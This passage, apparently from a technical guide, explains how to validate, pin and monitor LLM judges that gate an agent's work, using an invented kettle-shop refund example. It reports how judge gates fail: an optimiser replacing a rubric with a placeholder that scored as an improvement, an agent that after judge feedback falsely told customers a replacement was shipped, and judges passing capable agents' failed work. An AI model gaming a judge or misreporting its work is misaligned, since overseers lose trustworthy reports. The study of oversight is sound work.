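All 359 pairs in the validation came from one agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, but the researchers applied the judge to five agents, including one that ran on the same model as the judge. The labels don't show whether the judge was equally accurate on the other four.

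*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers who study search engines often test a judge on old systems and then trust it with new ones that work differently. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting judges, borrows the principle from measurement theory that scores are valid only for a particular interpretation in a particular context. Calling a judge "validated" therefore means little without naming the tasks and the agent. A judge-gated strategy can itself change this context, because the agent responds to the judge's comments.

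The labels used to test a judge should also be separate from those used to improve it, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises. Rosset and colleagues ran 32 experiments while developing the Universal Verifier, and each one could have fitted the judge to its labels.

The same guide recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's verdicts and people's, and says a judge below about 0.2 isn't worth using. These are rules of thumb for deciding whether a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average. The kettle judge from the first example scores 0.50 and still passes 20% of failures, so meeting the 0.4 threshold doesn't make a judge safe to use for closing requests.

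### Why a judge can't certify its own strategy

If the gating judge also measures whether the gate helped, the result is circular. In the retry example, the kettle agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks that the judge passes from 48% to 80%. A report based on the judge's verdicts would show a 32-point gain, although the agent still succeeds on only 40% of tasks.

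Dietz and colleagues found the same effect in real data. For search systems entered in a 2024 competition, they re-sorted each system's results using Umbrela, a judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query. They then scored the re-sorted results with both Umbrela's ratings and people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's ratings but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's. The two sets of scores also differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the re-sorting.

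Yet people rated the results higher after the re-sorting. The judge was useful inside the system but could no longer measure how well the system worked.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further, arguing that using a model's judgment to justify judgments of the same kind is circular, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. This is right about a system made only of models, but it doesn't rule out judge-gated strategies, because human ratings and payment records provide evidence that doesn't come from a model. In the search study, human ratings confirmed a real gain.

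Circularity can do more damage when a system is searching for higher scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable scores, so the surrounding code filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, which lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

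*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited by AI search tools, has a sensible checklist for avoiding these problems. It advises researchers to use different model families to produce and judge the work, hide from the judge which version it is grading, and keep at least one measure that doesn't involve a judge. For the shop, that measure could be the refund in the payment records.

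Tan and colleagues followed the last of these rules. When their judge found that an agent had ignored an instruction, they rewrote the skill to emphasise that instruction and ran the failed task again. They counted a success only if the benchmark's own code confirmed it. On average, 16% of the new attempts succeeded.

### Telling a gain from luck

Part of that 16% comes from retrying alone, because some failed tasks would have succeeded on a second try with the original instructions. A fair comparison runs the old and new strategies the same number of times on the same tasks.

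Suppose the shop tries both strategies on copies of 300 past orders. The new one succeeds where the old one fails on 42 orders, and the reverse happens on 18. The other 240 orders don't affect the difference. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of orders, the gain is (b − c)/n, or 8 points, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This comes to 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 3 to 13 points. If the old strategy succeeded on 60% of orders and the shop had used different orders for each strategy, the interval would be about 0 to 16 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the same orders are hard for both strategies.

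Results from small test sets can look more convincing than they are. Wahi reports that one round of changes raised success by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for development and by 10.5 points on the 19 cases held back for testing. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the gain on the held-back cases amounts to only two cases.

### Groups that an average hides

The same judge can be good at one part of a job and poor at another. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on the colour-related aspects, but models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model (kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing the judge separately in each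 domain and reporting how many it passes.

A judge can pass against raters overall but fail within a particular group. Omar and colleagues tested models on chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. With the best prompt for each, four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A shop with customers in several countries could have the same problem if all its labels come from one office.

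Non-inferiority testing suits this premise because it only requires that the new strategy not harm any group by more than the margin. The shop should name the groups and the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can choose groups that hide a loss or a margin wide enough to allow the loss.

### Ruling out a rare error

An average can be acceptable while a costly error is still too common. If the judge's true false-pass rate is f, and failed runs are independent, the chance that it passes none of 150 failures is (1 − f)^150. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

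f = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

If people label 150 runs as failures and the judge has passed none of them, its false-pass rate is below about 2% at the conventional 95% confidence level. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failures, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Finding the failures can take most of the effort. An agent that fails 40% of the time produces 150 failures in about 375 runs, but one that fails 10% of the time needs about 1,500 runs. If the shop only wants to know how many of its accepted results are wrong, it can read 150 random accepted runs. If all are correct, fewer than about 2% of accepted results are wrong. This takes less work, but the result holds only while the agent's success rate stays about the same.

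A perfect score is also hard to achieve. A judge whose actual false-pass rate is 1% has only a 22% chance of rejecting every one of 150 failures. A team that wants to allow one false pass and still show a rate below 2% needs 236 failures. It has to choose the number in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. The failures should also come from different tasks.

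### What different people count as enough

Calderon and colleagues consider a judge justified once it is as good as another human annotator. This is reasonable for a shop where one staff member's reading already closes a request, because it seems unfair to expect more of the judge. The judge may even be the better choice, since replacing a person's label with the model's increased agreement in 49 of the 71 cases where models passed Omar and colleagues' test with a standard prompt.

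But even at the same level of agreement, a judge used as a default can do more harm than Ann, Ben and Cem, because it may make the same mistake on every similar request until someone notices. Those three tend to make different mistakes, and they can ask a colleague about an odd case.

Others want evidence from the setting where the judge will work. Peng and colleagues want it even for the strongest models they tested. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, uses the alternative annotator test as its main requirement for a judge and applies it to 45 solutions to its own legal problems.

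*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of grading with models. It tested them on essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and records of agents ordering DNA, all of which people had already graded. The simplest method, which gave the model the whole rubric in one prompt, generally did best, and the researchers recommend it as the default. Letting a model rewrite the rubric, or splitting the rubric into weighted parts, usually didn't help and sometimes made the grades much worse.

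With GPT-4.1, the simple method's scores on the DNA task differed from the experts' by an average of about 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 6. That result comes from only 70 runs, each graded by one expert. The method also matched or beat non-experts on essays and biology at less than a thousandth of the cost, but each of those comparisons included only three non-experts. Dev and colleagues still urge developers to check their graders against experts before deployment. Their default is therefore a starting point for building a grader, a much smaller commitment than letting a judge close requests by default.

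Wahi would let a judge advise but base the final decision on fixed rules and measurements. The strongest reason is that persuasion can't get bad work past a fixed rule. In Wahi's system, a model reviews each proposed change, but it can't overrule a mechanical check such as a limit on the number of edits. After the change goes in, the system reruns its tests and reverses the change if the score falls.

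Even so, judges remain part of the decision. In two of Wahi's ten test suites, which cover commercial contracts, a model decides whether each case passes, so the final measurement is itself a judge's verdict. Wahi also lists three kinds of failure that no fixed rule can prevent. In the shop, code can block a closing when it finds no refund, but a gate made only of code would miss a misleading message to the customer.

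Another view is that a judge may act alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Wahi's own records offer some of the best support for it. Over about 50 rounds, the reviewing model approved six changes that then lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed all six, so the mistakes wasted only computing time. A wrongly closed refund request is harder to undo, because the shop has to find out about it first and some customers won't complain.

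The best guide to how much evidence the shop needs is therefore how easily it can find and undo a mistake. A judge that sorts drafts for a person to read could become the default after a modest test. For a judge that closes requests, there should also be evidence from the strategy's own runs that wrong closings are rare. Human-level agreement is useful evidence for either judge, but it supports only the first two premises.

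### Releasing the strategy in stages

No single test can provide all the evidence, because some problems appear only in real use. Finding a bad judge takes the fewest resources in an offline test on recorded runs and copied orders, which should also measure resource use. In a 100-case test, Wahi found that proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million. A gate that often asks for another attempt could therefore use far more tokens on agent runs than on judging.

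The next step is silent running, in which the judge grades live requests but nobody acts on its verdicts and staff work as before. This shows how the judge handles the real mix of requests, including ones nobody thought to test. The shop can also add runs that it knows failed. Wahi does something similar with test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. But the agent still doesn't see the judge's comments at this stage.

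A limited release shows how the agent reacts to those comments. The shop applies the strategy to a small random share of requests, such as 10%, and people read a sample of the results. The share has to be random because volunteers would again choose requests that suit the judge. This stage also tests whether the shop can switch the strategy off and find every request it affected.

The strategy becomes the default only after that, and people keep reading a sample. If the judge changes at any stage, some of the evidence may no longer apply.

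### An illustrative decision for the kettle agent

Every number in this example is invented. The shop's agent currently makes one attempt at each request, and staff read the result before closing it. Under the proposed default, the judge reads the run together with the payment records. If the judge passes the run and code confirms the payment, the shop closes the request without a person reading it. Otherwise, the agent gets the judge's comments and one more attempt. After a second rejection, staff take over.

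The shop chooses two limits of its own before testing. The judge's false-pass rate must be below 2%, and the rate of wrong closings may rise by no more than 3 percentage points among either returns or exchanges. The shop then tries both strategies on copies of 300 past orders (220 returns and 80 exchanges). Separate readers, who can't see any verdicts, decide which results are right.

| Premise | Evidence | Met? |
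|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches people | On 375 older runs, the judge passed 0 of 150 failures and 203 of 225 successes | Yes |
| 2. Matches on the strategy's own runs | It wrongly closed 1 of 220 returns and 6 of 80 exchanges | Returns only |
| 3. Improves an independent result | Readers found the agent's final result right on 204 orders, up from 180 | Yes |
| 4. Exceeds noise | 42 orders went better and 18 went worse, a gain of 8 points (3 to 13) | Yes |
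| 5. Harms no group | Staff had wrongly closed 2 returns and 2 exchanges, all on other orders | Returns only |
| 6. Justifies its cost | Staff read 103 results instead of 300, saving about 13 hours | Yes |
| 7. Can be reversed | The shop can restore staff reading in a minute and reopen any request | Yes, for small refunds |

Across all orders, wrong closings rise from 4 to 7 in 300, an increase of 1 point, which looks acceptable. Among exchanges, however, they rise from 2 to 6 in 80, an increase of 5 points, which is over the limit. Most of these errors came on second attempts, after the judge had faulted the agent for not confirming the replacement. The agent then told the customer that the replacement was on its way, although it had only reserved the item. No older run contained this mistake, so the perfect score on 150 failures could not have revealed it.

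For returns, the new strategy wrongly closed 1 of the 220 orders that staff had handled correctly. With 95% confidence, the true rate of such errors is below 2.1%, so the increase in wrong closings is within the 3-point limit.

The shop therefore plans to make the strategy the default for returns under $100, while staff continue to read all exchanges and larger refunds. It runs the judge silently for two weeks, then uses the strategy on a random 10% of eligible returns for a month. Staff read every result that month and find no new kind of error, so the shop goes ahead.

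After that, staff read 100 random accepted results each week, and the shop goes back to having staff read every result if 4 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate rises to 8%, the rule has about a 96% chance of catching it in the first week.

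## What identifies a judge, and what pinning does and does not fix

The shop let its judge close small returns partly because the judge had passed none of 150 labelled failures. That result applies only to the combination of model version, prompt, settings and surrounding code that was tested. If any of these changes, the shop no longer knows the judge's false-pass rate, even if the judge's name stays the same.

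A judge's identity is everything that determines its verdicts. Pinning means fixing the judge to one recorded identity so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. The team running the judge controls most of that identity, but the model provider controls the rest.

### The parts of a judge's identity

| Part | How it can change | Can the shop fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider points a name at a newer model, or retires the old one | Yes, until the provider retires it |
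| System prompt (the judge's standing instructions) | An engineer edits it, or a tool adds text of its own | Yes, if the shop controls the whole request |
| Rubric text | Someone rewords a criterion, or a model writes a new rubric | Yes |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | A default changes, or a new model drops a setting | Partly, because the provider decides which settings exist |
| Evidence selection | New code picks different screenshots or shortens the record | Yes |
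| Output parser (the code that turns the reply into a verdict) | New code treats unclear replies differently | Yes |
| Voting rule | The shop adds a judge or combines verdicts in a new way | Yes |
| Serving system | The provider updates its hardware, request routing, safety filters or sampling code | Only if the shop runs the model itself |

Changing a smaller part of a judge can matter as much as changing the model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined a judge that checked whether database queries answered the questions they were written for. The judge, GPT-4o mini, saw the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.42 on a random sample but only 0.04 on 234 cases drawn mainly from those it had rejected. It often called grades in the result rows,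 such as "E" and "z", "invalid" when they were legitimate codes.

When the researchers removed the result rows but kept the same model, kappa on the 234 cases rose to 0.37. False fails dropped from 77% to 7%, but false passes rose from 14% to 60%. A team that looked only at kappa would have called this an improvement and might have missed that the judge now passed most of the bad queries.

The voting rule had an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-5.4 mini. From the same individual verdicts, they got a kappa of 0.57 when they rejected a query only if both judges objected, and 0.07 when they rejected it if either did.

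How a parser handles unreadable replies can change a judge's results. In a pilot test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for free-text verdicts, and the code couldn't find one in about 24% of the replies. Many had hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, probably because the reasoning budget was unusually low. Requiring a fixed reply format removed nearly all of these failures. A parser that counted unreadable replies as rejections would have produced many false fails.

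A prompt can also contain text that the shop never wrote. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten models and found that command-line tools add instructions and tool descriptions to each request. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings shifted by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1 when requests went through such a tool instead of being sent directly. The study tested moral questions, not agent runs, but a judge that runs inside a coding tool is also exposed to added text. The shop should therefore keep the complete request as well as its own prompt template.

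A judge's reasoning settings may not show how much it actually reasons. Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason at low effort, and it produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used 7. It makes sense to record how many reasoning tokens the judge used as well as how many it was allowed.

Some settings available on one model are unavailable on the next. Many judges run at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next token every time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow them to turn reasoning off, so a team that moves its judge to Astra has to give up temperature zero.

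### Aliases, snapshots and revision hashes

An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. For example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. A snapshot names one fixed version, often by its date, as in gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the equivalent is a revision hash, which identifies one exact set of files. The model's name isn't enough, because its owner can upload new files under the same name.

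Liu and colleagues published an access record with dated snapshots for the two OpenAI judges, the undated name claude-opus-4-7 for Claude, and access dates in April and May 2026. For Qwen3.6-27B, which they ran themselves, they also list the hardware, settings and serving software, and refer readers to their released files for the revision hash. The record is better than most, but it gives the serving software version only as "0.6.x", so someone repeating the work could use a different release.

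According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, an undated name refers to a fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. This contradicts the researchers' warning that the Claude judge may change without notice because Anthropic gives it no dated name. It also contradicts *LLM API versioning and model migration*, a guide for developers, which says Anthropic silently updates the model behind the name claude-sonnet-4-6.

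The confusion is understandable, because undated names used to be aliases. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* in 2025, aliases moved to the newest snapshot, usually within a week of its release. Undated names from before the 4.6 generation are still aliases on Anthropic's own service. So claude-sonnet-4-5 can switch to a newer snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and claude-sonnet-4-6 can't.

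OpenAI's position on its newest models is less clear. It lists dated names up to GPT-5.5 but only undated ones for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls gpt-6-astra the "default snapshot" and describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, which suggests that the name is fixed. But the page doesn't include a promise like Anthropic's that an update would get a new name. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI also wrote that it keeps "iterating" on its models and that scores for earlier models came from recent snapshots, so those scores might differ slightly from published values. Until OpenAI is more explicit, a careful team should treat gpt-6-astra as probably fixed.

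The models behind some other OpenAI names do change. OpenAI's *Models* describes Chat Latest as the latest Instant model used in ChatGPT, and in May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the developer service without renaming it.

*LLM API versioning and model migration* reports that Google emails users two weeks before changing the model behind an auto-updating alias. The guide isn't from Google and is wrong about Claude, so anyone using a Gemini judge should confirm the notice period with Google. Liu and colleagues found no dated name for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

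### How long a snapshot lasts

A hosted snapshot is available only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 got six months. But for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, OpenAI lists a notice date of October 14, 2026 and a shutdown date of January 14, 2027, only three months later, and gives no reason for the shorter period.

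That list includes gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, the snapshot that Liu and colleagues recorded for their production judge. After January, nobody will be able to repeat that part of the audit through OpenAI's standard service, even with a careful record. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Anthropic sets a separate retirement schedule for each model name. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro on Google's platform, but the older one became unavailable during the study.

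Providers can also withdraw other parts of a judge. OpenAI has scheduled its hosted prompts and the graders in its evaluation service to shut down on November 30, 2026. A team that keeps its prompts and rubrics in its own code avoids this problem. It can also use a program to check the shutdown dates in OpenAI's model list.

### The identity record and the check

The shop should store an identity record with every verdict. Here is an invented one for its returns judge:

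| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Run and verdict | Return 18204, pass |
| Time | December 4, 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Model requested | claude-sonnet-4-6 |
| Model reported in the reply | claude-sonnet-4-6 |
| System prompt | Version 12, hash 9f31c2 |
| Rubric | Small returns, version 7, hash 41be08 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, reasoning off, at most 2,000 output tokens |
| Reasoning tokens used | 0 |
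| Evidence selection | Version 5: all actions, up to 48 screenshots, payment record |
| Complete request | Hash c07d5a, text stored separately |
| Parser | Version 3: unreadable replies and refusals go to staff |
| Voting rule | One call |
| Serving route | Anthropic's own service, client library version |

Each hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. Huang kept a similar record for 23 combinations of model and settings, with the model's name, the reasoning setting, the dates of use and a hash of the rules for building each request. The results below show why the dates were worth recording.

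Before the judge reads a run, the shop's code compares the prompt, rubric, settings and software versions with the approved record. After the judge replies, the code compares the model named in the reply with the approved one. If anything differs or is missing, the shop doesn't act on the verdict and staff read the run.

The same rule applies to comparisons over time. If the pass rate was 60% in October and 66% in November, the code should not report a 6-point improvement unless both months' verdicts came from judges with the same identity. The time, the run and the number of reasoning tokens will vary, so they don't have to match.

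Pinning catches some common accidents, such as when an engineer edits the rubric and forgets to mention it, or when the software that sends requests switches to a cheaper model because the usual one is busy.

Aliases complicate the check. If the shop requests claude-sonnet-4-5 and the reply names claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, a check for an exact match will reject every verdict. The shop can look up which version an alias stands for with the Models API, described in Anthropic's *Ein Modell abrufen* ("retrieve a model"), but it's simpler to request the dated name.

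The check relies on the provider's label for the model. If a provider changed the model but kept reporting the old name, the two names would still match. The check also can't detect changes in the serving system, and it doesn't show whether the judge would give the same verdict if asked again.

### The same judge can give different verdicts

Ayyagari measured how often this happens. Four judges on Google's cloud platform, running at temperature zero, graded chat answers from ten models. Each judge graded the same answers ten times, so only the judging could vary.

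The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the two verdicts differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If nine runs prefer one answer and the tenth prefers the other, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, and the item's flip rate is 20%. An even split gives 56%. The judge's overall flip rate is the average across all items.

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate in the study was 9.7%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in about one in eight items, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

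These changes had little effect on Gemini's ranking of the models. Its top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, although some models in the middle swapped places. The two Sonnet judges were less stable, and the members of their top three or top five changed in roughly half of pairs of runs.

A stable ranking wouldn't help the shop, because the shop acts on single verdicts. If its judge had Gemini's flip rate and graded the same 1,000 returns twice, about 49 verdicts would change. Staff shouldn't be able to rerun the judge whenever they dislike a rejection, because some reruns would pass by luck. Any repeat grading should follow a voting rule that is part of the judge's identity.

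"Pinned" means less in this study than its title suggests. Ayyagari requested the judges under what the paper describes as aliases and relied on the reported version never changing. A hidden version change is still unlikely to explain the flips. Under Anthropic's rules, claude-sonnet-4-6 was a fixed snapshot all along, and it flipped 3.6% of the time. In a pilot with 80 requests, Haiku flipped 2.9% of the time under its dated name.

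Haiku's rate in the pilot is about twenty times its rate in the main study. The pilot compared different answers and used a different reply format, so a judge's stability seems to depend on the task as well as the model. The shop therefore has to measure the rate on its own runs.

The study didn't establish why verdicts change at temperature zero. Earlier research suggests that rounding is one cause. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on which other requests it is handling, and a different order can change the rounding enough to change the next token. The true flip rates may be higher than measured, because the platform may sometimes have returned a saved reply instead of running the model again.

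### When behaviour changes under a fixed name

A fixed name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour over weeks either. Between two rounds of Huang's data collection, claude-sonnet-4-6 began refusing to answer two dilemmas involving a vet. During the same period, it refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate these dilemmas with reasoning off or at low effort, but none of the 480 with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens. Huang also found that the model's response biases shifted over seven weeks.

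Anthropic says the weights behind this name don't change, so the most likely cause is a change in the software around the model. Anthropic acknowledges that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the name stays the same, and that this occasionally alters behaviour slightly. A new safety classifier, which screens requests and replies, would explain the sudden refusals, but users can't confirm this.

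A judge for a shop that sells pet medicines might start refusing to grade returns of those products. If the parser counted refusals as failures, the pass rate would drop even though the agent was working as well as before, and the identity check would show no problem.

Serving faults can be harder to spot. According to *LLM API versioning and model migration*, Anthropic once disclosed that an error in its sampling software had affected only certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and customers couldn't see the batch size. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* explains that a dated snapshot is identical on every cloud platform, but that customers can choose between a global endpoint, which routes requests dynamically, and a regional one. Choosing a regional endpoint removes one source of variation, but the serving software can still change.

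The shop can recognise a real change only if it knows how much its judge normally varies. Huang sent identical prompts again after days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. All three ran at temperature 1, which allows random variation, and their average positions on the dilemmas barely moved. So 86% agreement with last month's answers would be normal for Luna but a cause for concern with Sonnet. The shop can detect such changes by re-grading an anchor set, a fixed group of runs with frozen human labels.

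A shop that hosts an open-weight model controls the serving system and avoids the risk that a provider will retire the model. In Liu and colleagues' audit, self-hosted Qwen was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.71. Qwen cost about $0.10 per 1,000 questions and Opus cost $30, although the Qwen estimate covers only the rental of a cheap graphics card and no staff time. Verdicts could still vary from run to run if the server processes several requests together, so the shop still needs to measure the flip rate.

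### Whether to keep an outdated judge

Pinning a judge preserves its mistakes. If Liu and colleagues had only pinned their production judge, it would have kept rejecting good queries because of the grade "z". Newer models often judge better, and an alias switches to them automatically.

Upgrading a judge's model can reduce false passes but increase false fails, as it did when Rosset and colleagues gave WebVoyager's judge a newer model. A shop worried about wrong closings would welcome that trade, but its staff would have far more rejected runs to read. If the change arrived through an alias, the shop might blame the agent for the extra rejections. Any correction based on the old error rates would also be wrong.

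Pinning lets the shop test the new judge first and choose when to switch. This is a good reason to pin any judge that closes requests or produces figures that are compared over time. A judge that only sorts drafts for a person to read can reasonably use an alias, since a change would do little harm.

Pinning lets a team decide when to replace a judge. But if nobody reviews the judge, it will stay in place until the provider retires it, and the team will then have to choose a replacement in a hurry. It's better to set a review date when approving the judge, and to start testing a replacement as soon as the provider announces a shutdown date.

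Liu and colleagues re-audit their judges whenever the database's structure or a model snapshot changes, rather than on fixed dates. That is sensible for changes they can see, but it would have missed the new refusals from claude-sonnet-4-6 because the model's name never changed, so the shop also needs scheduled checks.

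## Detecting a changed judge and replacing one safely

When an agent's score falls, the agent may have got worse or the judge may have changed. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents on long tasks, reports a case where only the judge changed. In March 2026 the system's developers graded a benchmark run with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and got 80.39%. By July they no longer had access to that model, so they graded the same outputs with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and got 77.27%. The new judge was usually stricter. For example, it checked that a file existed where the old judge had accepted the agent's claim that it did.

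If the developers had graded only new work with the new judge, they might have looked for a fault in the agent. They avoided this mistake because they had kept the old outputs and could grade them with both judges.

### Separating the two causes with anchors

The shop can make this comparison a routine check by regrading an anchor set at intervals. The set's recorded runs and human labels never change, so a new version of the agent can't affect the grades. If the grades move by more than the judge's normal variation, something on the judge's side has changed.

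The shop must store each anchor with all the evidence the judge might use, including the payment records as they stood that day. It should keep the raw recording as well as the selected screenshots, so that a fault in the code that selects them also affects the grades. The anchors should include plenty of failures and borderline runs, because a changed judge may still grade easy runs correctly.

Yitao Li builds an alarm on this idea in *Who Drifted*. It tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label. With pass as 1 and fail as 0, a false pass is a gap of +1, a false fail is −1 and agreement is 0. On the 100 labelled runs from the first section, the kettle judge made 8 false passes and 6 false fails, so its normal gap is +0.02. Li rescales gaps to run from 0 to 1:

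g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The normal value for the kettle judge is therefore 0.51. An evidence total starts at 1, and each time the judge grades an anchor again, the program multiplies the total by

1 + λ(0.51 − g)

where λ is the size of a bet that the judge has become stricter. The program chooses λ using earlier grades only. With λ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, a false fail multiplies the total by 1.255, a false pass by 0.755 and an agreement by 1.005. If the judge hasn't changed, these average out to exactly 1, so the total has no tendency to grow.

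Jean Ville proved that the total in such a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts and however often someone checks it. A matching total, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If the shop raises an alarm when either total reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1 in 10.

Suppose a new version of the judge makes 30 false fails and 2 false passes per 100 anchors. The total would typically reach 20 after about 45 anchor grades, or about 225 returns if the shop grades one anchor after every fifth return.

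### Assigning the cause

A separate alarm watches the live scores and sounds when they fall. Li's rule combines the two alarms, using a waiting period of W items:

| What happens | Cause assigned |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm sounds | None |
| The anchor alarm sounds, no later than W items after any live alarm | The judge |
| The live alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm doesn't sound within W items | The product |

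The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores. Without the wait, the live alarm could go off before there was enough evidence from the anchors, and the team would blame the product for the lower scores.

Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 chat answers, with the judge changing at item 300. The judge graded one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the anchor alarm sounded in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the change. Two of those alarms apparently came too early, since another table in the paper reports 97% detection in the same setting. With 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, the alarm sounded in 4 of 60 runs.

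The rule never identified the product as the cause when the judge version changed, but it had little chance of making that error because the new judge was more lenient and the live alarm responds only to falling scores. A stricter prompt was a better test because it lowered live scores. In that test, the rule identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 items, and in 91 of 120 with a waiting period of 50.

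In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the right answer. That is reasonable if the team takes "judge" to mean that it should fix the judge and then check the product again. When only the product got worse, the rule identified this in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and wrongly identified the judge as the cause in 2.

The usual alternative did much worse, raising a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. Li describes it as a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, which a team repeats on the latest anchor grades after every new one. When nothing has changed, a single z-test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time, but running it hundreds of times makes at least one false alarm much more likely.

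The method held up on a set of text summaries, where it detected 50 of 60 version changes and attributed all 120 stricter-prompt runs to the judge. But three things would need attention before the shop relied on it:

- Li calculates the normal gap from stored grades, so it is exact. A live judge changes some verdicts from one grading to the next, and a test that runs indefinitely will eventually mistake a small error in the baseline for a real change. The shop should average several gradings to set the baseline.
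- False passes and false fails cancel out in the average gap. A judge that made 20 false passes and 18 false fails would have the same gap of +0.02 and might never trigger the alarm. Running separate tests on successes and failures fixes this, though the threshold has to rise from 20 to 40 to keep false alarms at 10%.
- A delay of 500 items is too long for a judge that closes requests. The shop should also grade the whole anchor set at once on a schedule, and immediately if anything in the identity record changes.

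The human labels can go out of date too. If the shop decides store credit is now an acceptable refund, the judge will disagree with old labels because it is following the new policy. Someone then has to relabel the affected anchors and set a new baseline.

### When the judge is stable but still wrong

Anchors can show that the judge still grades old runs as it used to, but not that it grades the current agent's runs correctly. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured how much this matters for coding agents. Three judges assessed code changes written by successive versions of an agent, and the software's own tests determined which changes worked. Each judge was tested on 20 pairs of versions, giving 60 comparisons.

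In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors detectably favoured one version over the other. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement that the test results could not establish. The judges also passed a larger share of the failed work from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. An anchor alarm would never have gone off, because the judges did not change.

Correcting for the judge's errors with rates measured on the previous version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In a customer-service test where judges read the whole conversation, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the benchmark score.

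The coding judges saw only the final code, and software tests are an imperfect reference, so the exact figures may not apply to the kettle shop. But the blind spot comes from how an anchor set is designed, and the only remedy is to keep labelling recent runs as well.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Sooner or later the shop will replace its judge on purpose. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item as

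score = g(w · z + b)

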